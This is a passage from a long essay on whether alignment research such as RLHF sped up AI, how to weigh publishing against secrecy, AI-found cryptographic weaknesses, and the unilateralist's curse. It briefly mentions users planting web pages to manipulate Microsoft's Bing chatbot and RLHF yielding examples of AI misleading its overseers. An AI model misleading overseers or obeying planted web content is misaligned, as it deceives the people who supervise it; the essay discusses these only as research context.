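He never expected RLHF to be enough for very powerful AI. People can't reliably rate actions whose consequences they don't understand, and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was interested in harder methods, such as having AI systems help people judge difficult work. Like RLHF, these methods require a model that can learn from a limited supply of expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical, so they weren't interested in the problems that would arise once it worked. He wanted to get RLHF working first so that people could start on the methods that depended on it.

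### A few days

Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF made little difference to what AI companies earned, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then somebody else would almost certainly have developed it. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would resist new ones.

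In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own contribution, not all work on RLHF.

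A commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that, by the same reasoning, scaling up language models would be harmless, and that most science mainly makes things happen sooner. This seems right, because when rivals are close behind, being first does less good and less harm, but the work can still be good or bad on balance.

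Christiano's favourite argument against the work is better. He had expected the harder methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at smaller scales. RLHF was ready in 2019, before those methods could use it, a little like the shipping firm's theorem, which was ready in March for software that wasn't due until September.

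### Ten billion dollars

Habryka replied in the comments about two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He also thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. In his estimate, these two effects together advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing a bottleneck to selling AI.

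He also denied that others would soon have done the same. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his case. In that time, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka recalled, though he wasn't certain, that Christiano used to argue that if RLHF were commercially important, more people who cared about capabilities would be working on it. ChatGPT's success is evidence against that inference. Conjecture adds that before ChatGPT there were few cutting-edge researchers and they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one might not have occurred to the others.

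Christiano answered that OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since GPT-3, but the public had not noticed. ChatGPT was new in that it talked directly to ordinary users and was easy to access. He thought the public would have found out how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4, if not before. GPT-4 came out about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT sped up public awareness by no more than that, and AGI by less, because much of the work leading to AGI didn't depend on public excitement.

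### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, partly because it ignored replaceability. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also asked Habryka how much was being invested in AI in total.

Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well AI products did. That half came to $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of it. He found this plausible because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years.

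Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He readily accepted that $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5% on that definition. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The usual calculation from a share of the effort gives a similar answer. If 1% more effort makes progress 0.5% faster, an increase of 2–5% for one year brings AGI forward by four to nine days.

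| | Christiano | Habryka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No special multiplier | 3–5 times that of other AI spending |
| How history works | Mostly driven by fundamentals | More contingent and random |
| ChatGPT brought AGI forward by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small | At least half |

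The multiplier accounts for most of the gap. Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, while most AI spending goes on applications that do little to speed it up. If we take a typical value from each range, his estimate is five to six times Christiano's. A multiplier of four leaves a factor of about 1.5 to explain. Habryka attributed the rest to a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and to the extra investment attracting still more.

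The size of the base matters just as much, and one commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. If total investment was $100 billion and ChatGPT still added $10 billion, the increase was 10%, and Christiano's conversion rate gives four or five weeks instead of one or two. Counting only the money that goes towards AGI would shrink the base further, but also applying Habryka's multiplier would then count the same thing twice.

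Christiano also complained that if every event got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credit would add up to far more than the total, because OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the invention of transformers also needed a share. But he then noticed a flaw in this objection, which is that the variances of independent causes add up, rather than the sizes of their effects. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion, so there is room for many causes of that size.

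Neither of them thought that counting weeks captured everything. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more than them, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public want regulation.

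### Who would have done it instead?

Christiano was confident that someone else would have used RLHF. He thought that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the idea if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. A team at an unconnected laboratory would have been better evidence.

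*What just happened?* (2026), by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, extends this argument. According to Ngo, the people most likely to have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't were also alignment researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway. Each could be right about the effect of their own departure but wrong about what would have happened if everyone who reasoned this way had left, which is the same structure as Häggström's simultaneous proofs.

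The size of the effect therefore depends on what the baseline removes. Removing Christiano's contribution might delay AI by a few days, and removing ChatGPT by a few weeks. *the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* removes much more, describing a history in which the leading AI companies never had their early focus on safety and people learn about language models only in 2025. The piece is fiction, so it is not evidence that the delay would have lasted that long. But someone who blames "the alignment community" for ChatGPT is using a baseline much closer to this one than to Christiano's.

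### Was RLHF better than imitation?

Christiano thought the best evidence came from comparing two OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and had trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. He thought the difference in quality was real but modest. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less obvious one after that. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from the day it came out.

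Because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, this comparison can show what reinforcement learning added, but not what human feedback added. The newer model also came out only a few days before ChatGPT, so nobody could see how much excitement it would have caused by itself, behind an interface meant for developers. The older model had been available since about March 2022 without causing a sensation, which could be because it was worse or because it was harder to use.

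Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. He assumes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but the InstructGPT paper makes this comparison with ordinary GPT-3 and uses the supervised model as the baseline for scoring all the others. The finding shows that InstructGPT's training helped a great deal, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, could still have supplied most of the benefit.

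In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. It quickly became notorious for aggressive and erratic replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka treated it as a test of the next best alternative to RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave it with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

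It was a messy trial because nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. It often repeated itself, which earlier models trained without RLHF didn't do, so poor training data may have been to blame. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to influence it. But the episode exposed a weakness in Christiano's comparison. Two models can give similar answers to ordinary questions and still behave very differently when thousands of people are trying to provoke them, and a company worried about its reputation cares a lot about the worst answers. One commenter suggested that RLHF did little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which fits both sides' evidence.

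Even if Habryka was right about Bing, chatbots might still have become viable without RLHF. A company whose first attempt failed would have tried again with better data. How far RLHF shifted the arrival of viable chatbots depends on how long that would have taken, which we can't infer from one bad launch.

### Do small gains compound?

Conjecture used a graph of exponential growth to illustrate its argument that small early gains have large consequences. In the comments on Conjecture's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the "small" gain on the graph was equivalent to between a third and a half of the time remaining before catastrophe. Shah also argued that compounding does not enlarge a gain's effect on timing, because every later level of capability arrives sooner by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a 5% gain. This holds whenever the pace of progress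 depends only on how advanced the field already is, even if growth is faster than exponential.

Conjecture replied with an example about money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment now, and that investment grows by 20% a year, it grows to over $12 billion after ten years. But if the whole field's investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra $2 billion makes the field reach each later level of investment about 40 days sooner, whether in the first year or the tenth.

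The argument does hold when a gain makes later progress permanently faster. Suppose AGI is ten years away, and excitement about a chatbot attracts enough people and money to make all AI research 1% faster from then on. AGI would arrive 36 days early. If the speedup lasted only a year, AGI would arrive less than four days early. Habryka's concern about new competitors involves a lasting speedup, because a company that joins the race usually stays in it for years.

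Making AI look a year more advanced can also bring powerful AI forward by less than a year, because it takes time to make chips, train researchers and build products, however impressive AI looks. Christiano thought it very plausible that a one-year shift of this kind in 2023 would bring powerful AI forward by only about six months. A commenter from AI Impacts described preliminary data that gave some reason for caution about this, since a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards in the technologies they had looked at. The data were limited and the analysis was far from rigorous.

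Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed small accelerations, the total would soon become large. Christiano replied with a rough calculation of the harm from these side effects as a fraction of the good that safety research does:

A × B × C

A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1–10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities as a share of how much they would if they tried to, which he put at 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which he put at 10. The harm is then 1–10% of the benefit. Further corrections brought his estimate down to about 1%.

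He thought the main disagreement was about B. Many people in AI safety seemed to put it near 100%, or even near 1,000% for the best alignment work. At 1,000%, the harm would equal or exceed the benefit. If Habryka is right about RLHF, at least one safety project had a very high B. But RLHF is the most commercially successful alignment technique so far, so it's a poor guide to the typical project.

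### What has changed since 2023

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*), Christiano said that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he didn't think this was clear. He was glad that governments were already discussing AI. He said he had pretty much expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his work had mostly made it happen sooner. He still thought alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

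He now guessed that if AI slowed down by a year, between half and two-thirds of that year would be lost later, as people caught up on the easy improvements. Let c be the fraction lost and v the value of a later year relative to a present one. Speeding AI up then does no net harm if c × v is at least 1. That requires v to be at least 2 if c is a half, or at least 1.5 if c is two-thirds. A modest disagreement about either number is therefore enough to change whether speeding AI up does net harm.

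Whether faster progress is good or bad can also change over time. In early 2023, Christiano thought it had probably gone from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change at about GPT-2. By Christiano's dating, much of his RLHF work took place while faster progress was still good. But ChatGPT came out more than two years after GPT-3, and if RLHF's main effect was to help ChatGPT succeed, most of the acceleration came when he considered it harmful.

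Ngo's later history shifts some of the blame from RLHF to the models it was meant for. He reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified building larger language models partly by arguing that alignment researchers needed them. Irving recalled that when the models struggled to follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company. Christiano had also told Habryka that the strongest case against safety researchers' influence was their part in training language models, not RLHF. If RLHF gave OpenAI an extra reason to build GPT-3, its effect on when transformative AI arrives could be much larger than the effect of ChatGPT's chat training.

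By 2026, RLHF was only one of several ways to make a model useful. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* notes that even models without chat training are becoming more flexible because of better data and an extra stage called midtraining. Developers also use AI systems as raters, fit models to people's preferences without a separate reward model, and apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check.

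These alternatives make it less plausible that chatbots would have stayed unusable for long without RLHF. But most of them came after ChatGPT had shown how much money chatbots could make, and several are modified versions of RLHF, so they don't establish how soon anyone would have found a substitute otherwise. Some may even add to RLHF's effect. If practice with RLHF taught companies to run reinforcement learning on large language models sooner, it also hastened the training on checkable problems that now drives much of AI's progress. Habryka's estimate, which is based on investment, leaves this out. But Schulman had developed the main algorithm, PPO, in his own work on reinforcement learning, so companies would have had it anyway.

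### The size or the sign?

Estimates of RLHF's effect still differ by a factor of ten or more, but all of them are fairly small. If a year's delay adds 0.9 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, as in the earlier example, Christiano's few days lowered that chance by about 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, about the same as the robustness paper's four days. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, it lowered the chance by between 0.07 and 0.14 percentage points, or at most about one chance in 700. Even on Habryka's figures, RLHF was worth developing if, by making powerful AI safer, it raised the chance of survival by slightly more than that.

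People also disagree about whether RLHF helps make AI safer. Some critics think it hides a model's bad behaviour without removing the cause, which makes the real problems harder to study. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF gives them realistic examples of AI misleading its overseers. Others think that no method based on human ratings will work on very powerful AI. Christiano accepts that, if true, this would be a strong argument against his work, because most of its benefits would be imaginary, but he doesn't think anyone has shown it. A better estimate of how many weeks RLHF sped up AI wouldn't resolve either disagreement. Ngo is certain that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI, but he says he isn't confident that this has been bad for the world.

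## Deciding whether to pursue, postpone or publish

A research group that has estimated a project's effects can do the work openly, do it but share the results with only a few people, postpone it, or drop it. The best choice depends on what the results would do and who would receive them.

Take the robustness paper again. By bringing superintelligence forward by four days, it cost humanity about one chance in 10,000 of survival. Call that cost 1, and let b be the paper's benefit to safety, in the same units, if every safety researcher can read it. Suppose that sharing the paper with a few trusted groups would provide 60% of the benefit and cause 25% of the acceleration. Then

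Value of publishing = b − 1

Value of sharing narrowly = 0.6b − 0.25

If the team has no other worthwhile project, dropping the paper is worth zero. The team should then drop it if b is below about 0.4, share it narrowly if b is between about 0.4 and 1.9, and publish it if b is higher. When b is 1.5, publishing is worth 0.5, so a team that compared publishing only with dropping the paper would publish. But narrow sharing is worth 0.65, and if the same people could do another project worth 0.8, they should drop the paper.

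Postponing makes sense when an expected development would change these numbers. With no route around technology A, unlocking it in year 0 let unsafe AI arrive first, but unlocking it in year 9 did no harm because the safety theory was ready by then. If no such development is expected, postponing only delays both the benefits and the harms.

### How long secrets last

Steiner rejects both ignoring dual use and avoiding it altogether, but his advice depends on the audience. He thinks machine-learning researchers who heard about alignment two months ago probably need to hear more about caution, while regular LessWrong readers need more encouragement to do dual-use research.

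He is more sceptical of doing research and keeping it secret. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, he advises people mostly not to do research that would be bad for others to know about. He accepts that a group may learn something surprising partway through its research and decide not to publish. Secrecy can also help a group in a strong position whose competitors might otherwise beat it to a nearby red node, and he expects more of it as companies get close to superintelligence. But in 2023 he wanted even the largest organisations to publish, because "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly". He guessed that readers would disagree with him most about this, since organisations from MIRI to Anthropic had kept research secret and expected to benefit.

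How quickly a secret loses value depends on the rediscovery rate. If other groups would find a result twice a year on average, the chance that nobody else has it after six months is about 37%. If they would find it once every five years, the chance is about 90%. In a busy field, a result is therefore unlikely to stay secret until superintelligence arrives, but it may stay secret long enough for a defence to be ready.

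A commenter on Steiner's post worried that safety researchers who follow policies against spreading dangerous information may not hear about new ideas that capabilities researchers discuss constantly. The commenter's example was AgentGPT, a program that had a language model pursue a goal in a series of steps. Some people had expected such programs, but they surprised many who worried about alignment. The commenter still thought that, on balance, people should keep the policies.

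There is good reason to include more safety researchers when sharing a result narrowly, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 recipients has a 5% chance of leaking the result within a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 64%. With five recipients, it is 23%. A group that wants to inform most of the field should probably plan for the result to become public.

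### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result does more for people who want to misuse it or for people trying to stop them. Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the result themselves or heard it from other attackers. It also does little for attackers who can't understand it, or who lack the money or other knowledge needed to apply it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but not make it. They warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, because a hostile government might not need the paper but plenty of less capable people might.

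The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the danger or be unable to act on a warning. It also matters how many more people would look for a defence after reading the paper, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard that defence would be to spread. A centrifuge design, for example, helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

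The answers to most of these questions are favorable for software flaws, so there is a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also common enough that attackers may well find them even if nobody publishes them.

AI researchers borrowed this practice from computer security in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

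Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social behavior. In one 2019 case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real voices, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it prevents it.

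The table sets their two examples beside a weakness in widely used cryptography, which has something in common with each.

| | Software flaw | AI that imitates voices | Weakness in widely used cryptography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often | Some would | Increasingly, as AI improves |
| Could they use it? | Easily, with ready-made code | Easily, with a ready-made tool | Depends on the computing power needed |
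| Is there a complete defence? | Usually | No | Yes, if the replacement is sound |
| Can the defence spread quickly? | Yes | No | No, because so many systems have to change |

The case for publishing software flaws has weakened since 2020. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models were finding so many bugs that people were struggling to verify and fix them all. If a patch now takes months because of this backlog, a researcher who publishes a flaw after one month may be helping attackers exploit it.

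Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. An idea, detailed results, code, a trained model and an easy-to-use tool each help different people. The idea matters most to skilled rivals who could do everything else themselves. Code matters more to people who couldn't write it, and a trained model to people who couldn't afford to train one. Withholding code probably protects less now that AI can write so much of it, although the models in Epoch AI's test couldn't fully reproduce a training method even when they had probably read about it.

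Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, but they suggest that the same questions apply to accidents if careless users replace attackers. In Steiner's game, the careless users are the red players, and the defence is a method of making superintelligence safe. Nobody currently has such a method, so there is no defence to spread. The usual justification for publishing a software flaw, that a patch will follow in a few weeks, therefore doesn't apply to an alignment paper that helps a red player.

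### The interpretability debate

In 2023, alignment researchers debated whether to publish work on interpretability, which tries to find out what happens inside a model. Someone who understands why a network works may also see how to build a better one. A small example is H3, a 2022 language-model architecture whose designers tested it on a task taken from Anthropic's research into how models continue repeated patterns.

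Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), recommended deciding case by case. If work had a high potential to advance capabilities, researchers would first show it to a few trusted people. They would publish the rest widely. This is the narrow option from the robustness example, and it has the same difficulty. Somebody has to estimate how much the work would advance capabilities before seeing what other people do with it.

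The large laboratories went on publishing. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for looking inside its Gemma models, in 2024, and Anthropic made its tools for tracing a model's internal steps freely available in 2025. Publishing seems the better policy for most interpretability research. A leading AI company can still use a discovery it keeps secret to build more powerful models, so secrecy doesn't slow the company that may be closest to superintelligence. It does keep the discovery from university groups and small non-profits, which do a good deal of safety research. The case for publishing is weaker when a discovery would let several companies catch up with a more careful leader.

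### Three discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic had to decide three times in 2026 what to do with a discovery about cryptography, the last time together with OpenAI.

| Discovery | Was the affected system in use? | Who heard early | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on HAWK | No | HAWK's designers, in June | The full attack and code, on 28 July |
| Attack on structured lattices | Yes, but no computer could carry out the attack | Outside cryptographers, on 16 November | The papers, on 30 November |
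| Weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Yes | The US government | A warning, without the methods |

HAWK was a candidate to become an official American standard for digital signatures. An attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for its smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Publishing the attack endangered nobody because nobody was relying on HAWK, and its designers withdrew it before anyone could start. If the standards body had approved HAWK and banks had spent five years installing it, the same paper would have given criminals time to use the attack before banks could replace HAWK.

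Secrecy would also have achieved little, because a separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). And publication lets outsiders check the work. Two researchers at Anthropic who weren't experts in cryptography took nearly a month to become confident in another of Claude's results, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher.

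The November discovery was harder to judge, because it concerned some of the post-quantum standards that people were being told to adopt. By then cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes how its 21 members advise researchers on disclosing an advance and reaching the people it affects. Anthropic gave several of the group's members two weeks to study the results before publishing them.

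CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and would take far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest version of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical. The discovery matters because it shows that a kind of mathematical structure in the standards can be exploited, and CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. People choosing their new encryption could use that information immediately. CIRG advised them to continue moving to new encryption, pick the highest security level they could support, and make their systems easy to change again.

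Even two weeks of narrow sharing had a downside. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours spread throughout, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of encryption.

In the December case, the order of events decides whether publication does harm. Let m be the month in which users finish moving to new encryption, a the month in which attackers find the weakness by themselves, and p the month in which somebody publishes the method. Users are exposed for

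max(0, m − min(a, p)) months

Suppose that users who receive a warning today finish in month 6, and that without one they would finish in month 36.

| What the companies do | Exposure if attackers find it in month 3 | Exposure if attackers find it in month 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never do the research | 33 months | 24 months |
| Warn users and withhold the method | 3 months | None |
| Warn users and publish the method today | 6 months | 6 months |

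Warning people and withholding the method is best in both columns. Even immediate publication is better than never doing the research, but only because the warning makes users move two and a half years sooner. If users ignore the warning and still finish in month 36, withholding the method leads to the same exposure as never doing the research, while publishing the method today leads to 36 months of exposure. Almost all the value of this research therefore comes from getting users to act.

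Much of the internet will probably take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to change its encryption, so the method may need to stay secret well after the companies are safe. The companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards matter because a capable model can move people into the Goldilocks zone, or beyond it, by making the discovery for them.

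A warning can't be entirely safe, because it has to tell defenders what to replace, and attackers can read it too. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Attackers also learn from such a warning that there is something to find, which they couldn't be sure of if they were trying an untested idea.

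The formula leaves out the harm to messages recorded before their senders changed to new encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns in its advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Someone who recorded a message in 2025 can decrypt it whenever the method becomes available, even if the sender has since changed encryption. The change protects future messages, but the old ones stay safe only while the method is kept secret and nobody else finds the weakness. So publication may never become harmless for a diplomat's files, whereas a signature that has to be valid for one afternoon is no longer in danger once everyone has switched.

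Users can make the next case easier by shortening m in advance. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to quickly replace one algorithm with another. If everyone could do this in a week, a cryptographic weakness would be much more like an ordinary software flaw.

### Stopping the research itself

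The American government has since gone further than withholding methods. The NSA told AI laboratories to halt AI-enabled research on encryption while it considers tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). These could include security clearances for people doing sensitive work and limits on how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

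*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing down discovery itself. Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks openness and hostile testing are a large part of why modern cryptography is strong. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her distinction between disclosure and discovery is still sound, because in the table above users are exposed for longest when the research is never done.

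Some further discoveries are more valuable than others. Once users know they have to abandon an old encryption method, finding a second weakness in it may make them hurry but won't change what they have to do, and it creates another secret that could leak. Finding a weakness in the new standards is much more useful to defenders, because they can still change their plans before they finish installing the standards. Pausing AI-enabled work on the old methods alone could therefore be reasonable for a few months. Halting all AI-enabled work on encryption would also stop people from testing the new systems when the results would be most useful.

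CIRG wants the laboratories to tell cryptographers more, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Although attackers would learn which systems to leave alone, defenders could use the same information to choose which to adopt, and they can't get it from a list of successful attacks.

### The unilateralist's curse

All this assumes that one group decides. When several groups have the same result, any of them can publish it, so the decision falls to whichever is most optimistic about the effects of publishing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper.

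Suppose ten groups each have a result that would do harm if released. Each judges carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish. To get the overall chance back down to 10%, each group would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%.

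The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same bad argument, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of release stays near 10%. Real groups are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and know each other but have different interests.

One remedy is for groups to consult each other before acting. If a group may publish only when at least one other group agrees, the chance of a harmful release falls from 65% to 26%. Requiring two others to agree lowers it to 7%. This rule rarely blocks a good release when many groups know the result, because enough of them will support it. But if only two groups know, and each approves a good release 90% of the time, requiring both to agree lets it through only 81% of the time. Consultation also doesn't help much if the groups share the same bad argument.

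Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that groups should take account of other groups' decisions, even when they can't talk to each other. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or harmful, and every group judges correctly 90% of the time. If a group thinks it should publish, the odds that the release is good are 9 to 1. If it learns that one other group considered publishing and decided against it, the odds become even, and a second such decision makes them 9 to 1 against. A group that would be the first to publish should ask whether it was the first to make the discovery or only the first to think that publishing was a good idea.

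The groups can also defer to a vote or to somebody they all accept. Secrecy makes these remedies harder, because a group can't ask for advice about a result without revealing something about it, and may not know who else has it. A trusted third party can help. Anthropic and OpenAI made their December discoveries separately, and each consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. CIRG could offer the same kind of advice to researchers who don't want to deal with a security agency, or who live in another country.

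Shevlane and Dafoe address a related problem, which is that researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to leave this out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would still have researchers consider the chance that attackers would discover the result for themselves.

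This rule seems to contradict the counterfactual standard, which gives replaceability a lot of weight, but several groups that each make little difference alone can together bring a result forward by years, as with the simultaneous proofs of Parisi's conjecture. The rule works well when enough of the field follows it. If a rival is certain to publish next week regardless, a group that holds back delays the result by only a week, and it would be odd to ignore that. The rule also doesn't prevent the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups all ask what the whole field should do, and each gets the answer wrong 10% of the time, the harmful result will still be released 65% of the time.

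The curse also applies when any one body can block a publication. If ten bodies have this power, and each independently blocks a good paper by mistake 10% of the time, the paper has only a 35% chance of appearing. When anyone can publish, one group can undo another's caution, as the students at Brown could undo OpenAI's over GPT-2. But letting any security agency or company veto research on encryption would suppress many of the warnings that users need before they will change their systems.

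## Problems of measurement and rival standards

Researchers could improve many estimates of arrival shifts with more data, for example by counting rival groups more carefully or measuring how much faster a field moves as it grows. But no amount of data would show what would have happened without a project, or how to divide an effect that several groups produced together. Some people would rather judge research by a different standard.

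### The history that didn't happen

Forecasters usually improve by checking their predictions against events, but someone who estimates how far a paper shifted an arrival date can't do this. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2030, but one thinks a certain paper brought it forward by a week and the other thinks three years. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, both were right about the date, but nobody will ever learn which of them was right about the paper's effect.

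Experiments help only a little. A funder with 200 similar proposals could pick 100 by lottery and compare how soon the two groups got results. That would measure how much sooner the winners finished, which can be very different from how much sooner the world had the results. If a grant lets a team finish in month 4 instead of month 12, but another team would have finished in month 6, the grant brought the result forward by two months, not eight. The losers may also read the winners' papers and change their plans, so they no longer show what would have happened without the grants. And superintelligence will arrive only once, so there is no set of arrivals over which to average a grant's effect.

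The baseline is even harder to estimate when other people react to the project. Suppose a company plans to release a product in month 12, and its closest rival, which had been aiming for month 24, moves its target to month 15 when it hears about the plan. The company is bringing the product forward by twelve months, but if it knows only the rival's new target, it might conclude that the figure is three. A company can also overestimate its effect. If a rival that would have finished in month 15 gave up when it heard about the plan, the company will see no competitors and may think it is years ahead.

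Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes reactions of the first kind. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, thinks the company put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. It also sped up Chinese developers, in Zarkesh's view, because they could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic partly caused what these rivals were doing in 2026, so their work is weaker evidence that they would have built powerful AI without Anthropic.

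People also react to restraint. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run. Suppose the delay is three months and a rival is one month behind. The new level of capability arrives one month late if the rival carries on, and three months late if the rival also waits. Zarkesh sees OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss as an "olive branch", because companies that want to slow down together need a shared measure of progress. The benefit of publishing it depends largely on whether other companies respond in kind, which OpenAI couldn't know beforehand.

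### Dividing up a joint effect

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes a well-known statement of the counterfactual standard from *Doing Good Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". The standard works well for one person making one choice, but it gives odd results when people add up or compare the effects of several contributors.

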